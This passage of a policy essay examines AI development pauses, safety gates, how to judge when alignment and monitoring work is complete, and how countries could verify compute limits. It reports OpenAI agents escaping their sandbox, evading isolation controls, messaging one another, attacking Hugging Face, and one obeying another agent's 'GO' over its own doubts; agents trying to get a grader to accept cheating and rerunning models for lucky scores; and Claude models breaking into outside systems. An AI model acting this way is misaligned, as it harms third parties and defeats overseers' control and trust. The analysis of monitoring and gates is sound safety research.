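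According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the overhang of chips accumulated during a pause matters little compared with the acceleration that will come from taking humans out of AI research. That is a good reason not to decide whether to pause based on the overhang. But the argument is less reassuring about what happens when development restarts, because automated researchers would then have all the accumulated chips to work with.

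OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence about what companies do with restricted computing power. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security for Astra, a new class of models that it suspected of critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra in the training workloads it examined fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

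The chips were busy, but OpenAI could have moved them back to Astra as soon as it lifted the restriction. An overhang can therefore build up even when no chips are idle. The figures also suggest that restricting one class of models may slow a company's research less than it appears to.

### What the Hugging Face break-in taught, and at what price

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of learning by experience because OpenAI and outside investigators have described it in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack. Agents that were stuck on hard tasks broke out onto the internet in search of answers. They also got around the controls meant to isolate them from one another and shared what they had found.

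METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary of their report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating. This effort did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were worried about.

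OpenAI learned several things that it might not have learned from weaker models. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed kept trying riskier things, so OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task looks impossible. The agents also influenced one another, which researchers would have missed if they had tested agents one at a time. One agent paused after recognizing that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another sent a "GO" message, although others refused to take part.

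OpenAI could still have learned most of this without the break-in. In late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were. Staff fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had found new weaknesses.

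OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Monitoring would not have spoiled the tests. A developer may have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, but it can still monitor the model.

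Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. At that rate, the money spent on the investigation would have paid for monitoring between $20 million and $75 million worth of model use. OpenAI also bore the costs of pausing some training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Hugging Face had its own costs, and had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

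OpenAI does not seem to have applied the lessons of its earlier experience widely enough. On July 20, it published an account of the long-running model, writing that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The same day, its investigators linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. After one model worked around its restrictions, OpenAI had built better monitoring for that model, but agents in another part of the company were running without it. Learning from use depends on sharing lessons with other teams before they repeat the same mistakes.

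The break-in persuaded people in a way that a finding from a sealed laboratory might not have. Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for supporting a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But people cannot count on such a mild warning. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht expected that most loss-of-control events frightening enough to move politicians would be catastrophic, and wanted safety policy in place before one happened.

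OpenAI has since moved closer to strict sequencing. In August it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, so it was still learning by building models.

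## Can anyone tell when safety work is complete?

Before OpenAI could end the hold on its largest planned run, it had to decide how much evidence of alignment was enough. Anyone who runs a gate has to make the same decision about the next model, and strict sequencing requires it for a whole phase.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish alignment scores, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests.

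The same gap is why Westover doubts that anyone can make a compelling safety case. It also affects MIRI's treaty, which might stay in force until experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Even if a survey showed that the experts agreed, they could still be wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public attempt to apply something like a completion test is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with METR's reviews of it. The report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was using only internally. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15, up from very low in its previous report, in February.

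*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

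METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

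METR had raised similar doubts before. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR questioned how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might recognize them as tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research.

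Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if its alignment tests missed pervasive misalignment in a model. It also lists as a limitation of its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. That would also weaken the argument from limited capability, on which METR mostly relied.

METR has since gained much better access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it saw extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)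 again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even with better access, much of the private evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot follow much of its reasoning.

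### Safe because weak, or safe because aligned

A model that lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe is safe because it can't cause one, so its developer can use it without knowing what it would do with more ability. Similarly, if a bank clerk who doesn't know the combination works beside a safe for ten years and steals nothing, we learn a lot about the lock but very little about the clerk's honesty.

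If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that is a good reason to let it through a gate, which concerns only that model, but it does not complete the safety phase, because the next model may not be weak. In Carlsmith's terms, the developer has learned that its frontier is still inside the safety range but has not widened that range. To complete the phase, researchers would need evidence that a model able to cause a catastrophe would not do so. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore supports a decision to keep using the July models but is little evidence that anyone has finished the safety work.

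Safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access can also make a model safe to use even if it is capable and misaligned, but only until models become good enough to get past them.

Evidence of alignment is hard to collect from weak models, for the same reason that the bank can learn so little from the clerk's record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those the median human would reach, but is still very worried about later models. Someone with these views could consider the safety phase nearly complete for the models of 2025 and far from complete for their successors.

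### Can AI finish the work sooner?

If safety research is slow because there are too few researchers, AI agents might speed it up. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules).

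For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read existing research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the results and posted them for all five agents, who then built on one another's work. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

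The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. A test of whether a safety phase is complete should probably work this way too, since excellent work on deception does not make up for doing nothing about jailbreaks.

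The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

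The comparison overstates how well the agents did relative to the human researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. Each winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A smaller experiment is closer to what staged development would need, where today's model might help make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet had been working to raise the early version's score on the same kind of audit, so the result may overstate how well the training would work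 elsewhere.

These results suggest that developers could work through a list of known, measurable failures much faster than they do now. They are weaker evidence of when the list is complete. Some failures have no benchmark, and so no score for agents to improve, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. Each attempt to fix one would take far longer than 30 minutes, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, so a model that passes today might need testing again after its next round.

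The study also illustrates how little passing a check can mean. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, yet scores for following instructions fell every time, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of the methods. The test had only 200 questions, too few to distinguish drops of that size from chance. The researchers write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

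### Can AI tell whether the work is good?

Much safety research has no score, so someone has to judge its quality. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make such judgments. They asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and then revise their ratings. They kept only the judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, leaving 92 pairs of proposals. *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

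Guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, it would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tries, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

A LessWrong commenter objected that *TASTE* gave neither the humans nor Fable a fair chance. The humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's rough estimate, while Fable wrote very little and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

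Even after discussion, and even on pairs of experiments the researchers felt strongly about, a human expert would be expected to disagree with the preferred choice almost a quarter of the time. Experts who disagree this often about which study to run will probably also disagree about whether a hundred finished studies are enough. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which experiment would teach them more.

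*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that an automated research program could produce a catastrophically misleading overall assessment of how safe the next generation of AI agents will be, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed on questions where people cannot easily check the answers, and researchers may then rely on those mistakes when they argue that the agents are safe and the safety phase can end.

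People would also struggle to keep up with the agents' work. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that the agents could not invent an explanation afterwards. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and at half an hour per paper, a person would need about 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, to read them all. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a similar problem in three projects at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-heavy changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression.

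Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but on the evidence from *TASTE*, a model's approval of a safety argument is not a reason to call the work finished.

### Observability can be lost

Observability may be no easier to complete, even though a developer can install a monitor and measure how much bad behavior it catches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

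AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as a property of the AI system, namely how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A company could therefore build a good monitoring system in January, keep it running as designed, and find in June that it was no longer good enough because the company was using it on a different model. Engineers cannot finish the work of making models easy to monitor while new models are still being developed.

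Monitoring can get worse after it has worked, which is awkward for any plan in which governance comes after observability. Suppose legislators wait until monitoring works, then require every company to report serious misbehavior within three days. If monitoring later gets worse, companies will see less misbehavior and report less of it. A regulator might take the drop in reports as a sign that misbehavior is declining.

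Developers could instead make observability a condition for every new model. A gate might require evidence that monitors work at least as well on the next model as on the current one, and a pass would lapse when the company replaced or substantially retrained the model. The condition would sometimes rule out a more capable design because it was harder to monitor. But while "Alignment is not solved", as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) puts it, developers have a strong reason to accept that drawback, because they are relying on monitors to catch whatever alignment training has missed.

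### The same gate, many times

Even a good test will sometimes pass an unsafe model, and under a gate rule developers repeat the test for every generation. Suppose that each new generation begins as an unsafe model and that the gate has a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The gate then stops all of the first n models with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

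| Generations | Gate misses 1% of unsafe models | Gate misses 10% of unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

If every generation of models is unsafe, a gate that catches nine out of ten unsafe models is more likely than not to have passed at least one after seven generations. After ten generations the chance is 65%, or 40% if only half the generations are unsafe.

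The miss rate may also rise as models get better at recognizing tests or become harder to monitor. If it started at 2% and doubled with each generation, the gate would have a 51% chance of passing at least one unsafe model within five generations. At a constant 2%, the chance would be just under 10%.

Developers can also retake the test. If a gate misses 10% of unsafe models, an unsafe model has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts when its developer makes only superficial changes between them. Chen and colleagues caught the agents in their study cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A regulator would have to limit retakes, or at least count them.

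The misses might not be independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that research agents share weights and training data, and that human researchers share biases. They may all overlook the same thing. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the gate has a blind spot that lets every unsafe model through, and a 90% chance that it catches them all. The chance of passing at least one unsafe model then stays at 10%, however many generations there are. On average, the gate still passes one unsafe model in ten, as it would if the misses were independent.

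Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind while investigating its own models. Some Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first used an AI agent to find the relevant records. They reported three incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Staff noticed only while preparing material for METR that the agent had missed a whole set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident that had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

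Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The earlier search had missed one of the four incidents, and careful reading of its 141,000 transcripts would not have found it because it was not among them. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often such searches fail.

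### What would make a pass believable?

A completion test would be more credible if people knew how often it was wrong. One team could build models with hidden faults and mix them with ordinary ones, and another team could try to find the faulty ones without knowing how many there were. If the testers caught 29 faulty models in a row, the miss rate would probably be below 10%, since a test that missed 10% would do that well only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show the rate was below 1%, they would need to catch about 300 in a row.

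Deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the real miss rate could be higher than the rate measured in the experiment. The result would still be more useful than calling misalignment "very unlikely", because outsiders could try to beat the test with better-hidden faults.

The evidence would also have to distinguish models that are aligned from models that are too weak to do serious harm. Researchers would need to study models that had the skills to do such harm, under containment that did not depend on the models behaving well. They would also need several kinds of evidence that rested on different assumptions, and tests that the training team had never seen. Cotra would add that the evidence should be public, because people cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Anthropic's redactions show how hard it will be to publish the evidence when the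 most informative parts would also help competitors.

Forecasts would help show whether a pass will hold for later models. Before training a new model, a developer could publish predictions of how it would behave on unfamiliar tests and how well monitors would work on it. Outsiders would compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions held up over several generations, including some large jumps in ability, people would have a reason to trust predictions about the next one. A badly wrong prediction would be a reason to reopen the safety phase.

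But developers can build such a record only by making new generations of models, which a strict halt would prevent. During a halt, researchers could practice on models below the limit, for example by using results from small models to predict how somewhat larger ones would behave. They would still have to argue that the pattern continued above the limit, where Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear.

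## Must verification be ready before limits are agreed?

A government needs compliance verification to find out whether a rival is secretly training another model, which even a perfect test of a model's safety would not reveal. Without such checks, a country that keeps its promises may fall behind one that cheats, so some people want engineers to build them before diplomats agree on limits. Under the emergency plan described earlier, the United States and China would instead make a deal using whatever checks they already have.

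Whether verification must be ready first depends on what the agreement forbids. An inspector can easily confirm that a data center is switched off, but it is much harder to find out what a running one is computing.

### What can countries check now?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged which kinds of agreement countries could verify immediately and which after five years of serious effort.

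| Example agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can accept the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can accept the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
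| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most proposed limits on advanced AI belong in the fifth row. The "no" there is deliberately pessimistic, because Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. A treaty that covered only the largest civilian sites would be easier to check.

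The last row includes military AI. President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep humans in charge of it, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Some checks need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Countries could start these with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government that gave the forbidden project only to loyal staff. The other three are security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues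 expect that cheats could get around these until engineers make substantial progress.

Inspectors could also visit data centers now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-site inspection "currently deployable" but points out that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well countries could find hidden sites. It measures each site's computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The table adds how long each site would take to do 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, assuming 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁵ operations in a month.

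| Size in H100 chips | What an outsider could see | Time to do 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months |

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 chips or more, provided nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten base this figure on one analysis, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center using more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

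Sales records help investigators trace AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest. That would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

There is a case for tracking chips before any limit is in force. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three make the special memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. With that tracking in place, the search for hidden sites would have to succeed only once, when a country joined the agreement. Each year without tracking adds more chips that the search would have to account for.

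### Telling training from ordinary use

After inspectors locate a data center, they still have to learn what it is doing. A treaty might forbid training a stronger model but allow companies to run existing models for customers on the same chips.

Power use can help reveal AI training because training repeats the same cycle of steps. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power readings could not reliably identify the work inside a data center. The technique has since improved. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites Gargiulo and Kulp, who could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cables. Some ways of disguising training still defeated this method.

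Even a sensor that is 97% accurate would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors used it to test 1,000 jobs, 10 of which were forbidden training, and it misclassified 3% of each kind. They would probably catch all or nearly all of the 10, but would also flag about 30 permitted jobs. About three out of four alarms would be false, so the inspectors would need another check to identify the real violations.

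A rival government is also unlikely to allow sensors on individual chips. A meter for the whole building is less intrusive, but it detects only regular cycles in power use, and workloads other than AI training can produce similar cycles.

If the available checks can't establish compliance, countries can switch the chips off. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted requires this wherever verification does not provide enough assurance, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats a shutdown as a last resort because a country would lose the economic benefits of running its existing models, which makes restraint much more expensive.

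Countries could therefore verify a halt long before they could verify a cap. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong writer who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that the missing tools "are what would let data centers turn back on".

### How a data center could prove what it ran

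The harder task is for an owner to prove to a rival that a data center that is still running is not training a prohibited model. The owner also wants to keep its models, data and customers' conversations secret.

Harack and colleagues propose using two data centers, one belonging to the country under inspection and one on neutral territory. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that could connect them. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. Together, the two designs would work roughly like this:

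1. Inspectors from both countries go through the first data center. They record which chips it contains and how the cables connect them, and confirm that data can leave only through known cables. Cameras, seals and sensors then reveal any later changes.
2. Engineers install the device on every cable that connects the site to the outside world. The operator keeps a full copy of whatever passes through, and the device sends the rival country a hash of each record.
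3. The operator declares what it ran, for example that it used an approved model to answer customers' questions.
4. The rival picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The operator sends those records, encrypted, to the neutral data center, which both countries inspect and neither can use alone.
5. Computers there hash the records again. If a new hash does not match the old one, the operator has changed something.
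6. The computers rerun the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded answers. They also run the rival's own tests, whose contents the operator cannot see.
7. Both countries learn whether the work followed the rules, and the computers delete the records.

The rival can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the rival checks k records at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were. The rival would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching an operator who falsified one in ten thousand.

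These steps show that the declared work happened, but the operator might also have used spare chips to train something else. To rule that out, inspectors have to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing took place, then checking whether the declared work adds up to the same total.

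The accuracy this requires depends on the size of the site. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, a site with 10,000 chips could hide about 5 × 10²³ operations a month, so its owner would need two months to complete a secret run of 10²⁴ operations. A site with 100,000 chips could hide five such runs every month. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the largest sites much more accurately, or divide them into smaller units and check each one.

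A cheat would also have to get the finished model out of the building. The device makes this difficult by rewriting the parts of a message, including its timing, where someone might hide extra information. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might still hide data in digits that look like random noise. But the device doesn't have to close every leak, as long as the remaining ones are slow. Smuggling out a trillion-byte model would take more than 30 years at a thousand bytes a second, but less than two weeks at a million.

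Neither country has to trust a chip that the other made, which matters because experts have no dependable way to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden functions. The hashes travel as light through a glass fiber, and a simple splitter gives the operator a copy of that light, so the operator can confirm that the rival is receiving correct hashes and nothing else.

One weakness of the scheme is that AI models do not always give the same answer twice, so an operator could pass off some deliberate changes as ordinary variation. Another is that the scheme cannot, by itself, verify work in which a model uses the internet, since the model can send and receive information while it works. Harack and colleagues noted this second weakness in 2025, and it matters more now that so much AI work consists of agents using outside websites and tools.

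The third weakness is the neutral data center. It would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and no publicly known method would protect it from the most capable governments. Harack and colleagues think builders could plausibly start immediately, but call the success or failure of such centers "a major crux for the future of AI verification". Each country might also insist on being able to wipe the computers if the agreement collapsed.

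### How long would the missing parts take?

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take several years. They estimate that a complete system that could verify compliance with rules on computation at scale would take a few years of intense work.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. For example, five engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $750,000 for six months. The complete system would cost far more, because it has to work at sites with 100,000 chips or more, survive attacks by a hostile government, and include the neutral data center.

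Some technology useful for verification already exists. Nvidia's recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets someone run a program on another party's machine without that party seeing the data. Two countries could use this to test a model without revealing either the model or the tests. But Nvidia did not design the H100 generation's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a government might attempt on chips in its own building.

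All of these estimates assume a serious effort. More than a year after the Oxford report, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described the engineers working on this technology as a small group. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still stated that the mechanisms varied in maturity and that practical arrangements would need more research and testing. The few years of intense work may therefore have barely begun.

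Governments have little reason to pay for verification work until they want an agreement, but they may not want an agreement until that work makes it affordable. Countries negotiating arms control faced much the same problem and dealt with it in several ways.

### What arms control suggests about order

The table lists six agreements by date.

| Agreement | Signed or opened for signature | In force | What other countries could check at the time |
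|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not all of those underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1, 1968 | March 5, 1970 | Some civilian nuclear sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 10, 1972 | March 26, 1975 | Very little |
| SALT I interim agreement | May 26, 1972 | October 3, 1972 | Missile silos and submarines, using satellites |
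| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 3, 1974 | December 11, 1990 | The approximate size of underground tests |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | Missiles, bases and a factory in each country, with inspectors on site |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the difference between the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests in early 1963 as a single number, how many inspections each country would allow per year. Scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

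The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned tests everywhere except underground. They agreed quickly because they could detect the other kinds of test from outside the testing country. Fallout declined, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Verification may have been partly an excuse for not banning all tests earlier, since weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing.

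The SALT I agreement also set a limit that existing methods could verify. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on their missiles. A cap on large data centers might similarly lead developers to work harder on algorithms or use smaller sites.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a limit before there was a good way to measure compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's tests from the tremors, but the estimate depended on the rock at the test site. The treaty required them to exchange information about the rock, which would have improved the estimates, but only when they ratified it. Ratification then stalled, partly over doubts about verification.

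In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists thought the estimates of the Soviet explosions' size were too high, because the rock at the main Soviet site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada. In August and September 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The governments signed a new protocol with better checks in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signing. Both governments could agree to the limit before good verification was ready, but confidence that they were keeping to it had to wait for better checks.

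AI negotiators would have less time, since 16 years of better algorithms would make a fixed cap on training useless.

The INF Treaty's verification methods were ready when its limits took effect. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with making such agreements possible, and note that the detailed negotiations took years. The treaty also eliminated a whole class of missiles, which made cheating easier to recognize because any missile of that class was a violation, whereas under a cap inspectors would have to work out whether a missile they found exceeded the limit. For the same reason, it is easier to verify that a data center is powered off than that it trains only small models.

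Countries agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its inspection system was fully developed. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency, founded in 1957, already inspected some sites, but its board did not settle the standard inspection agreement for the treaty until 1971. Its inspectors then concentrated on the material that countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a large secret uranium enrichment program. In 1997 the board approved a stronger protocol that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites, though countries could choose whether to accept it.

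The treaty has still been fairly successful. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and fear of attack also discouraged countries from building them. It could work despite weak checks partly because building a bomb usually takes years and requires rare materials, which gives other countries time to notice.

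AI planners may be repeating the agency's early mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Diplomats saw no practical way to verify a ban, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. A member could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the convention opened for signature, the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which its leaders considered of limited military use.

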